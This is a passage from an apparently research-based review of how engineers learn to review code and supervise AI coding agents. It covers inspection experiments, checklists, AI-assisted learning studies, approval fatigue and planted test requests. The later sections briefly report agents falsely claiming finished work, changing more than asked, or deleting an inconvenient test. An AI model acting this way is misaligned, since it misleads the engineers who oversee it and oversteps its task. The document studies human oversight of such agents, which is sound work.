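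Basili and colleagues then tested perspective-based reading with professional developers at NASA, 12 in a pilot in 1994 and 14 others in 1995. The developers first reviewed two requirements documents in their usual way, looking for types of problem that NASA had collected over the years. Two days later, each learned to read as a designer, a tester or a user, practised on a sample document, and reviewed two more. Those reading as testers had to invent a test for each requirement and ask, for example, whether another requirement would contradict the test's result.

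One document in each pair described NASA flight software and contained 15 planted defects. The other described either a cash machine, with 29 defects, or a parking garage, with 27. The researchers also combined individuals' lists in groups of three to estimate what a team would have found, although nobody worked in a team.

| | One person, usual reading | One person, assigned viewpoint | Simulated team, usual reading | Simulated team, assigned viewpoints |
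|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general documents | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, NASA documents | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, general documents | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, NASA documents | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

For individuals, only the 7.5-point gain on the general documents in 1995 was statistically significant, while both 1995 gains were significant for simulated teams. In the pilot, the NASA documents had been too long for one session, and the developers had not practised on a similar document. Basili and colleagues corrected both problems for 1995, which may be why detection in the NASA documents rose so much with either way of reading.

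Much of the teams' gain on the general documents in 1995 could have come from each person finding more defects, rather than from different viewpoints leading members to find different ones. If three people each had an independent 24.6% chance of finding any given defect, they would together find 57%. Raising each person's chance to 32.1% would increase the total to 69%, a gain of 12 points, compared with the simulated teams' gain of 14. This calculation is rough, because some defects are easier to find than others, but it suggests that dividing up the viewpoints added only a little.

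It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the training. Everyone used their usual method first, so by Wednesday they had already practised on two documents. The developers also read the general documents second on Monday, when they may have been tired, and first on Wednesday, which favoured the new technique on those documents. Basili and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They did not include an untrained comparison group because they had few volunteers and wanted all of them to benefit from the course. The developers received no feedback on their results between the two days, which makes a large practice effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

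### Replications and their explanations

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the test of defect-based reading with professional developers. Laitenberger and colleagues report that the method again outperformed ad hoc and checklist reading. However, two other experiments with students did not confirm the advantage. The researchers who ran them thought the students knew too little about the subject of the documents and "had to learn too many new things" at once.

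A later meta-analysis of all five experiments favoured defect-based reading, but the estimated effect was very uncertain. In another student experiment, which used scenarios based on a program's inputs, outputs and files, the ad hoc readers found more defects on average. The researchers thought differences in experience had distorted the comparison.

Lack of knowledge could plausibly make a technique fail, since a student who doesn't understand how a cruise control should behave can't write a good test for one. But researchers offered these explanations after seeing disappointing results, and did not test them. If the explanations are right, a course should teach a reading technique on software that trainees already know.

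The NASA results complicate that advice, because the developers there knew flight software well and individuals gained little on the flight documents. Several said they were tempted to return to their usual way of reading them. Less experienced developers seemed to follow the new procedure more closely, while one more experienced developer said, "I reverted to what I normally do." Years of experience in the assigned role were only weakly related to the share of defects people found.

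Some of the best reviewers may not follow a set procedure. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes how experts whom others had recommended as great reviewers worked on real code changes. They used opportunistic strategies to understand and evaluate each change. A course for senior engineers may therefore have to improve on habits that already work fairly well, though these observations don't show that a procedure would make expert reviewers worse.

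### Scenarios for reading code

Laitenberger and colleagues provide evidence more relevant to engineers, because their participants read code. They taught 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in three-day courses, ten developers at a time. The developers practised both checklist reading and perspective-based reading on parts of the company's own software, each 375 to 915 lines long, with the specification beside them.

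Each piece of code contained 8 to 16 defects that counted in the analysis. Its author or another experienced developer had planted defects like those the company usually found in testing, avoiding any that a compiler or similar tool would catch. The planted defects were therefore close to silent defects, although they came from people rather than an AI agent.

In experiments by Laitenberger and colleagues, pairs in which one person read as a tester and the other as a code analyst found more defects than pairs using the checklist, and spent less time per defect. Half of the groups learned the techniques in the opposite order, so practice is a much less likely explanation for the difference than it was at NASA. The researchers ran the comparison three times and combined the results, partly because ten pairs per run were too few to detect a moderate benefit reliably.

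The experiment does not show how much the developers improved after the course, because nobody read code in their usual way for comparison. It also measured pairs, so employers can't use it to estimate how much an engineer working alone would gain. One engineer could read the same change from both viewpoints, but this would take the combined time of two reviewers.

The developers found the checklist easier to use, even though it worked less well. An employer who chose a course by asking trainees which technique they preferred might therefore pick the less effective one.

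Perspective-based reading also leaves a record that a trainer can inspect. Laitenberger and colleagues used developers' written descriptions and test cases to confirm that the developers had followed the procedure. This record is more informative than a ticked box because a tester can't write down an expected result just by looking at the right line. Some AutoCAMS students, by contrast, opened every necessary reading and still accepted a false diagnosis.

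### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

Most companies have since replaced formal inspections with modern code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change on screen and leaves comments. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an instruction or a checklist would help reviewers find security flaws. The researchers recruited 150 people online to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. Of these participants, 71% had at least three years of professional experience.

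The code had two flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if a database error occurred. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. One group received no special instructions, while the other three were told to focus on security. Two of those three also had a checklist, either a general one or a shorter one tailored to this code. Both checklists included questions pointing to the two flaws.

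| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with 22-question checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with 7-question tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the instruction alone raised detection from 12% to 54%. This four- to fivefold increase is a very large effect for a sentence or two of text. Braz and colleagues describe an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but their figure is an odds ratio. The checklists did not reliably improve detection further, although with groups this small the study could have missed a modest benefit.

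The reviewers learned nothing new about recognising flaws from this reminder, so many of them must already have had the necessary knowledge and not used it. The engineers interviewed by Bappy and colleagues similarly described a security weakness and then left security out of their first prompt. The reminder may have worked better than the word "Verify" on the screen in Skitka's experiment because it specified the kind of problem to look for.

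But a reminder cannot supply missing knowledge. Sixteen people who had only the security instruction missed the outdated algorithm, and the reason they gave most often was a lack of knowledge or experience. Training could help them, but having taken a security course was not significantly related to finding either flaw. Considering vulnerabilities when writing their own code was related to finding both. People who care about security may acquire that habit and the relevant knowledge together, so this doesn't prove that teaching the habit would help people find flaws.

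The instruction might also have drawbacks that this experiment could not detect. Braz and colleagues had removed other problems from the code, so they could not test whether looking for security flaws makes reviewers miss ordinary bugs. Students in the letter-search experiment found more of the target they expected but no more of the other one. Braz and colleagues also measured only whether each reviewer found the two flaws, so the results do not show how much safe code the instructed reviewers criticised.

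### Checklists for ordinary defects

Earlier research on checklists had mixed results. In one experiment that Braz and colleagues describe, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems than those without one and raised half as many false alarms. This suggests the checklist made them better at telling real problems from correct code, rather than more inclined to report problems. Several other experiments found no significant difference between checklists and ad hoc reading.

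Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested a checklist on ordinary functional defects in a text editor written in Java. They analysed results from 67 developers at an Indian outsourcing company, most of whom did not regularly review code. One group had no aid, and a second had an 18-question checklist. A third had a guided version, with the same questions set out step by step for each class and method and the code to look at highlighted.

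| Share of defects found | No aid | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change, 3 defects | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| First large change, 9 defects | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Second large change, 10 defects | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Overall | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. The guided checklist had a significant advantage on the small change in one analysis, but not in another that compared all three groups. The ordinary checklist seemed to help with the second large change, but even the group using it found only 4% of the defects there. With so many comparisons, one or two such results could easily be due to chance. The guided group had only 15 people. Its median total review time was 53 minutes, compared with 42 for the group without an aid.

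Each planted defect had at least one related question on the checklist, so not knowing what to look for was probably not the developers' main problem. They may not have understood the code well enough to answer the checklist questions. After reviewing the large changes, they answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions correctly. More than half of the developers had also already worked over eight hours that day, which probably made the reviews harder.

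Teaching inexperienced reviewers to understand unfamiliar code might therefore help them more than giving them a better list. Laitenberger and colleagues mention training in program comprehension as another way to find more defects in inspections, though their experiment did not test it.

#### Training or an aid

The developers in this experiment had a short tutorial on the review screen but no training in finding defects. The checklist was an aid, so the results show how people review code with one in front of them. The NASA and Bosch experiments combined training with a procedure for people to follow during the test, so the gains could have come from the training, the procedure, or both.

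The experiments don't show whether procedures work only with training. The trained groups at NASA and Bosch improved and the untrained developers in India did not, but the experiments also differed in the material, the participants' experience and the procedure itself. To separate the effect of training from that of the procedure, researchers could teach a technique to half of a group of engineers, then give the written procedure to half of the trained engineers and half of the untrained ones during the test. If untrained engineers with the procedure did as well as trained ones, an employer could skip the course and build the procedure into its review software.

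The NASA developers took their test on the day of the lesson and the Bosch developers took theirs during the course, so neither experiment shows whether the benefit lasted. Testing trained engineers several weeks later, without the procedure, would show what they had learned to do unaided.

### Practising on AI-generated code

Teachers have begun to give students practice with faulty code from AI models. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a task to an AI assistant, which wrote a program in C, and the teaching platform ran it against hidden tests. If the program passed, the same AI model inserted a small bug. The platform checked that the faulty version ran but failed a test, then showed it to students. Some bugs were boundary errors, such as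 a loop that started one position beyond the end of an array.

Students could edit the code or send the assistant another prompt. When their first faulty program contained an inserted bug, 68% started by editing the code, compared with 45% when the assistant had made the mistake itself. Those who edited an inserted bug fixed it 92% of the time without going back to the assistant, compared with 63% for the assistant's own mistakes. They typically changed four characters to fix an inserted bug and 24 to fix the assistant's mistakes. Pădurean and colleagues caution against concluding that inserted bugs are inherently easier, because they inserted bugs only into correct programs.

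These figures measure repair after a known failure, not detection. The instructions warned students that the assistant was likely to make mistakes, and the platform showed them a failed test when they ran the code. An engineer facing a silent defect has no failed test to start from. The study also had no comparison group or later test of the students' skills, so it can't show that the exercise improved even their ability to repair code.

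Students said the exercise was useful practice in understanding, reviewing and debugging code, and had made them more careful about checking. These comments are weak evidence of learning, since the hotel-review tutorials were also popular but often ineffective.

The exercise could also teach students to judge code faulty too readily. The assistant's reply was a correct program only about 7% of the time, so a student could do well by assuming that every reply was wrong.

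Practice in debugging still has value because someone who finds a defect must also fix it, and four programmers in the coding experiment found a defect but failed to fix it. Pădurean and colleagues cite research showing that learning to write code does not automatically teach people to debug, and that beginners often make superficial edits without a clear idea of the cause. They describe two systems that provide practice. BugSpotter generates faulty programs for students to debug, and HypoCompass has students act as a teacher who must state and test hypotheses about what is wrong.

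The Auckland platform would need only modest changes to train students to detect faults. It could leave many of the assistant's programs correct and hide the test results until students had decided whether each program was faulty. Some weeks later, teachers could test these students and classmates who had done the original exercise on unfamiliar code, and compare how many faults each group found and how many correct programs it rejected.

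## Learning to program and to use coding agents: effects on the ability to check them

The developers in India who barely benefited from a checklist did not seem to understand the code they were reviewing. Engineers have usually gained that understanding by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, but agents now do much of the writing and fixing. Someone who learns a new tool with an AI's help might finish the work on time but still be unable to tell whether the AI's next piece of work is right.

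### Learning a library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program can run other jobs while it waits for one to finish.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One printed the passing seconds while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. All participants had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request.

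They then took a 14-question quiz without AI, worth 27 points, on code reading, debugging (finding and explaining errors) and the concepts behind Trio. People who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap of 17 points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but its size is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. The reported effect size implies a 95% interval from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

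People who had the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, all 26 of them completed both tasks, while four people without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, smaller on conceptual ones and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin plotted these scores without giving the exact numbers, and they had not planned the breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. The pattern is still worrying for supervision because debugging is the closest of the three skills to catching an agent's errors.

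The researchers suspect that people without AI learned to debug by making more mistakes. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, while the median participant with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to tell Python to wait for a function, so it never ran. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how many errors people met. If it is right, better agents will give engineers even fewer chances to learn this way.

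SICPers' *Opinionated Read*, a programmer's critique of the paper, objects that the quiz tested what participants could recall minutes after the task. A test a day or a week later might have given a different result. Participants also had no reason to learn Trio for their jobs and were told to work as fast as possible. An engineer who expects to use a library for months might study it more carefully, with or without AI.

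The groups were not perfectly matched either. Six of the people who worked without AI had got full marks on a short test of asynchronous programming beforehand, compared with three of those who worked with it. But an earlier pilot with 20 people had shown an even larger gap in quiz scores, which makes it less likely that the main result was due to chance. SICPers also interprets the results as showing that the least experienced programmers saved time by using AI without learning less, but that group had only four people, two of whom used AI.

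### Using AI without losing the lesson

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of the people who had the assistant and sorted nearly all of them into six patterns of use:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
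| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. This might suggest that engineers can use AI and still learn if they ask it to explain things.

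The table is much weaker evidence for that than the main result is for a loss of learning. Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, but participants chose how to use it. Participants who already understood asynchronous programming might have found it easier to ask good conceptual questions, and would have done better on the quiz anyway, while those who were lost might have kept asking the assistant to fix things. The researchers also identified the patterns after the experiment and report no statistical tests of the differences.

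The groups are also tiny. Individual quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points (calculated from the reported effect size), so the average for a group of two could easily be 15 points too high or too low. To test whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to tell a random half of the AI users to do it.

People who retyped the assistant's code by hand took longer than people who pasted it but did not score noticeably better, so making trainees copy out an agent's work is probably a waste of time.

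An employer that wants engineers to learn by writing code by hand may also have to check that they do. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, even though the researchers had made the rule more explicit.

### When an agent edits the code

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because an agent requires less of the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot, but it measured how well people understood their own code rather than whether they had learned a new skill.

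In one study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject each change. The other group used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students answered 12 questions about their own program, then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help.

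Students with the agent built a more accurate page in less time, but did much worse on the questions (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from more complete code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent group did worse at this. That adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because the tool affected how accurate the first version was.

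The test of understanding was also partly a test of memory, because students could see only the snippets of their code included in the questions, whereas a reviewer at work can open the file. The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question. It did not clearly do worse on the fourth, which asked how the page would behave if a particular snippet changed. This is encouraging, because a reviewer has to reason in that way about every change an agent proposes.

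Students who pasted the instructions in as a prompt, or accepted edits automatically, understood less. As in the Trio experiment, students chose how to work, so this does not show that these habits caused the poorer understanding.

Students who knew more about web development at the start understood their code better with either tool. But with the agent, beginners handed in work as accurate as the stronger students' work. A manager who saw only the finished work could not tell which students to trust to review the agent's next change.

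### Less understanding, but no worse code

The loss of understanding extends beyond beginners and beyond tests of memory. For *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers do one programming task with AI and another without, in varying order. The tasks included extending a game of Snake and writing a program for planning exams, and participants had 75 minutes for each.

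An AI model then wrote questions about each participant's code, such as where the program calculated the length of a game, or what problems could go unnoticed if someone removed a certain test. The researchers discarded the trivial and meaningless questions and marked the answers without knowing who had used AI. Participants could look at their code as they answered.

With AI, the median participant completed 84% of the task, compared with 35% without it. The median share of questions answered correctly was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjusting for the task, experience and other differences, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 11). The result became borderline in one of their checks for session-order effects, but its direction stayed the same.

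A loss of 6 points seems small given that students completed more than twice as much with AI, but the loss was far larger on the task where AI helped most, which was writing a set of tests from scratch. Students who did that task with AI answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 93% for those who did it without. Only 12 students did this task, so the figures are rough. The gap matters because an engineer who can't explain what the tests cover has little basis for trusting them to catch an agent's errors.

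A fourth experiment, *Echoes of AI*, seems to point the other way. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied whether code written with AI is harder for the next developer to change. They recruited 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new developers each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI.

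| | Building on code written with AI | Building on code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend the code | 136 min | 173 min |
| Average code quality afterwards, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of the code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.56 for the time taken). That is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to change. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase and got 75. In their analysis of code by habitual AI users, the plausible effects ranged from making the next developer 45% faster to making them 32% slower. They collected their data around the end of 2024, before coding agents were common, and nobody in the study handed an entire task to an agent.

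These results can all be true because the experiments tested different people on different things. Shen and Tamkin tested what programmers had learned about a library. Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested how well people understood code they had just produced. Borg and colleagues tested whether somebody else could work with the code. None of the developers in their second phase had written the original code, so the original programmer's poor understanding could hinder them only if it had made the code worse.

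An engineer who builds a booking system with an agent may produce code that is as tidy, and as quick for a new colleague to extend, as code written by hand. But if an agent later changes how the system handles refunds, that engineer may be slower to notice a mistake than someone who wrote the system by hand and had to work out how refunds should behave. None of these experiments tested this directly, since none planted errors in an AI's later work and counted how many of those errors people caught.

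It also makes sense that the losses were small for people who could reread their own code, written for familiar kinds of program, and larger for people who were learning something new and answered questions about it afterwards. Engineers who supervise agents in a language or library they have never used are closer to the second group.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

These experiments mostly measured people failing to learn new skills, although people often call the results "skill loss". To show that agents make experienced engineers forget how to debug, researchers would have to test the same engineers before and after months of using agents, because an hour with an assistant is too short to show it.

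AI can also temporarily give people abilities they never had. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which non-technical consultants could do more data science with AI, but not after they stopped having access to it. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

Longer records exist for competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website with no enforced limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to the entrants of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns fit the idea that qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support practice rather than replace it. However, users chose how to practise, and the more committed ones may have chosen differently, so the records cannot show how AI affected anyone's skill.

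Yao's distinction is still useful to employers because two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one is getting better. A company that wants to know whether its engineers can still check code therefore has to test them without AI from time to time.

### Courses on directing coding agents

Universities have begun to teach students to work with agents, and several of the courses cover checking. In the course described in *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026), students kept journals of how they used AI, which teachers used as the basis for two feedback sessions. The first, in week 4, covered prompting. The second, in week 8, covered reviewing and testing an agent's changes, and by then students had to record whether they had adopted a change, overridden it or been unable to verify it.

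The third option is a good idea because it might make someone who relies on passing tests stop and think. But the teachers wrote about the course while it was still running, before the session planned for week 13 to look back on how students' checking had changed.

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a class on a different part of supervision, choosing whether to use a "skill", which is an add-on for an agent. Students learn to treat this choice as a decision about what the agent is authorised to do. It is similar to answering the permission requests that developers often approve without looking. The paper also cites a review that found little rigorous evaluation of methods for teaching cybersecurity in the United States.

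Students at FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, could soon produce working software with agents but had trouble with other parts of the job. According to *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026), their course therefore teaches a light process that starts from a written specification and is meant to keep the software testable and maintainable.

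A specification does not keep students in control if the agent writes it. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto and de Freitas (2026) studied an assignment at a Brazilian university in which 18 pairs of students built applications from specifications, using agents. Agents wrote 69% of the specifications, sometimes from a prompt of a few words. Students credited themselves with half of the ideas and a fifth of the code, but most could not explain the code to a colleague or modify it without the agent. Pinto and de Freitas conclude that teachers should assess what students specify, review and can explain, and should use tools to enforce the process.

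#### Training for working developers

According to *Agentic Education* (2026), developers mainly learn to use AI coding tools from official documentation, informal tutorials and structured courses, and the tutorials tend to cover narrow uses. The paper presents a staged curriculum in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, teaches people to use Claude Code.

Accenture tested a tutor called Prompt Coach, which works inside the programmer's editor (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026, *Prompt Coach*). The tutor rates a prompt on eight qualities, including clarity, error handling and how easy the result would be to test. It also generates code from the prompt, without showing it to the developer, to find what would go wrong. It then gives the developer a question instead of a correction. If the code would fail on an empty list, for example, the question might be what the function should do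 with one.

Fifteen professional developers wrote prompts for three tasks, spent 60 minutes with the tutor, and then wrote prompts for three new tasks without it. Their average score rose from 63.0 to 71.7 out of 100. Scores for clarity did not improve, but those for error handling rose from 52.6 to 68.7 and those for stating constraints rose from 50.5 to 66.5. All 15 agreed that the tutor had improved their prompts.

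There was no comparison group and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from the second set of tasks being easier to write prompts for. The developers had also just spent an hour learning which eight qualities counted toward the score, so a better score shows that they learned what the tutor taught, but not that they would get better code or notice when the code was wrong.

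Even so, the tutor's questions are promising. Most programmers who missed a silent defect never tested anything specific to the task. Someone who has learned to ask about empty lists before the agent starts may also think to test the code with one afterwards. Researchers could test this by giving trained and untrained developers the same faulty code.

| Training | Length | Comparison group | Type of outcome | Result |
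|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Coach, 15 developers | 60 minutes | None | Satisfaction | All said their prompts had improved |
| Prompt Coach, 15 developers | 60 minutes | None | Knowledge | Prompt score rose from 63.0 to 71.7 |
| Assignment studied by Pinto and de Freitas, 18 pairs | One assignment | None | Knowledge | Most could not explain or modify the code without the agent |

Neither evaluation measured whether training made people faster or how many errors they caught. Pădurean and colleagues studied an exercise that comes closest, in which students repaired programs with inserted bugs, but those programs had already failed a test.

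Anthropic and OpenAI also offer interactive prompting tutorials, but Mehra and colleagues say that most such resources give fixed guidance that doesn't adapt to a developer's task or skill gaps. They cite no results on whether people who take these tutorials catch more errors.

#### Acceptance is a poor measure of skill

A course can also go wrong by copying what experienced users do. The newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, in *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, describes a study of developers using the Cursor editor. Those with more experience more often planned before asking the agent for code, and they accepted more of what it wrote. Accept rates were about 6% higher for every 6.6 years of experience. The newsletter recommends teaching developers to plan first.

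Planning is probably worth teaching, but a higher accept rate does not show that it works. Developers may accept more code because a good plan led the agent to write better code, or because they are checking less.

In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services company in India to work with no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger one, and expected about 5,000 to take part. Hidden tests score their code, including how it handles unusual cases. This is a better measure because a silent defect lowers the score even if the programmer thinks the work is finished. The researchers ran the experiment in August 2026 and have not yet reported results.

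The study will show whether people who know more about AI get more out of it, but not whether a course would help, because nobody was trained as part of the experiment and people with more AI expertise may differ in many other ways. Adding a group that took a course first would have answered that question with a fraction of the effort of bringing thousands of employees together.

### Tools that teach during the work

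A course takes engineers away from their work, so some developers of AI tools have tried to build teaching into the tools. Shen and Tamkin point to the Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code and to ChatGPT's Study Mode, which are meant to help users understand as they go. *Agentic Education* mentions CodeAid, an assistant for programming students that gives explanations and outlines solutions but does not write the finished code.

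These designs resemble the ways of using AI that were associated with high quiz scores in the Trio experiment, but participants in that experiment chose to ask for explanations. An explanation that appears automatically is easier to ignore. In the earlier experiment on assertions, even accurate explanations made programmers slower without improving their judgements.

Balepur and colleagues suggest making agents discourage low-effort prompts, write more readable code and leave some of the programming to the user. Leaving some programming to the user would probably take the most time, but it would also give engineers back some of the practice they have lost by using agents. A company could do this only for code that engineers will have to supervise for years, and let the agent write throwaway scripts alone.

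People may also pass over teaching tools for more convenient ones. Students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they reported understanding their code less well. If engineers can turn a learning mode off, many may do so when a deadline approaches.

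## Which results carry over to engineers overseeing long agent runs

Most of the training experiments involved no software agent, and none involved an agent that worked for hours. How far their results apply depends on which of an engineer's tasks the training is for. Watching a run, or approving actions when the agent asks for permission, resembles what pilots and process operators do. Reviewing a finished change is more like code inspection and, in some ways, baggage screening.

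| | Watching a run or approving its actions | Reviewing a finished change |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | Mostly the agent | The engineer |
| Typical sign of trouble | An odd command or an unexpected file | Often none, because the work looks complete |
| Time for a decision | Seconds | Minutes or hours |
| When a mistake comes to light | Sometimes at once, as when a command deletes files | Sometimes months later, or never |

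### How long agents run and when people step in

Most agent work comes in short bursts. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in early January, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. A project that takes all day may consist of many turns. The figures also cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude jobs that a script starts overnight.

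New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the logs can't show how many errors the experienced users let through.

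On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. Engineers therefore spend part of a long run choosing among options the agent proposes, and a course could include exercises in which the best option is missing.

Developers usually step in because the agent is not doing what they asked. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command the agent was about to run.

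Many engineers would like the agent to pause at set points. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites an experiment with 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way over a single confirmation at the end. These figures measure preferences, and people may not catch more errors with the check-ins they prefer. But pausing at milestones would break a long run into short reviews, so engineers would need training in reviewing more than in staying alert.

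Developers seem to want check-ins mainly for problems they have already had. Among those who had intervened because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted agents to pause when they used more than expected, compared with 20% of other developers. Experience made AutoCAMS students more careful in a similarly narrow way. Exposing trainees to failures may therefore be most useful for failures they have not yet met, since they are unlikely to ask for protection against those.

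### Watching a run and approving actions

Vigilance research applies most directly to long agent runs. A 45-minute run is longer than most of the laboratory sessions in which people's detection declined. A single 45-second turn is too short for much decline, so the problem is probably worst for someone who approves a long stream of requests while doing something else.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company later put the approval rate at 97%. If most requests are safe, the engineer is in much the same position as a baggage screener, because nearly all bags are safe too.

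The evidence favours training engineers with short bursts of planted bad requests and feedback, since similar training helped people searching for rare weapons. Warnings have less support, because developers who knew of incidents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely. Generic attention games also have little support, since vigilance training transferred best between tasks that required the same kind of judgement. Periodic scores are hard to provide during real work because nobody yet knows which approvals were mistakes.

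An employer could also plant fictional dangerous requests in live work, as airports do with images of weapons. The system would never carry out a planted request, even if the engineer approved it, and would then reveal that it was a test. At the European airport, a reliable score required 214 test images. If an engineer answers 100 requests a day and 2% are planted, reaching that number would take 107 working days. The model may well have changed by then, so planted requests would be more useful for practice than for grading individuals.

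Teaching engineers what to look at may be more promising than telling them to concentrate. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected code changes line by line or file by file were less likely to let through four kinds of action, including changes to production settings and destructive commands. Those developers may simply be more careful people, but a short routine, such as naming the files a command will touch before approving it, would give a tired engineer a specific task.

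A course on approving agent actions could soon become less useful, however. Auto mode uses classifiers, automated systems that sort actions into categories, to spare users most approval prompts. As more engineers use auto mode, they will need this skill less often.

### Reviewing a finished change

Training that slows a decline in attention matters less here, because a reviewer can stop, reread and run the code again. An engineer who reviews thirty small changes in an afternoon may still tire, but for most reviews the more useful skill is recognising a fault when looking straight at it, which X-Ray Tutor improved in baggage screeners.

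An agent usually presents a finished change as a success. In the survey, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents claiming to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Accepting such a claim is a commission error, and AutoCAMS students got better at avoiding such errors only after they had seen the aid give a false diagnosis. Practice with false claims of success therefore has more support than practice with runs that crash or fail their tests. Crashes and failed tests are easy to see, and a visible failure did not make programmers reliably more careful about silent defects.

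Agent failures are also less predictable than the faults and threats in most of the experiments. AutoCAMS students knew the set of faults in advance, and baggage screeners transferred their skill to new threats that were similar in shape to the old ones. An agent may omit a permission check in one run and delete an inconvenient test in the next. This strengthens the case for scenario-based reading over memorising a catalogue of bugs, because the reader doesn't need to have seen the fault before.

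Rare failures are another reason to practise. The psychologist Christopher Wickens, in slides for a National Academies meeting, notes that an automation failure can be rare across a population and unknown to the typical user. Suppose one agent run in 1,000 ends in a particular serious failure, and 30 engineers each supervise 200 runs a year. Each engineer has about an 18% chance of seeing the failure that year, but the team should expect six. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens recommends exposing people to a first failure in training, as a kind of inoculation. The team could do this by turning each failure into an exercise for the other 29 engineers.

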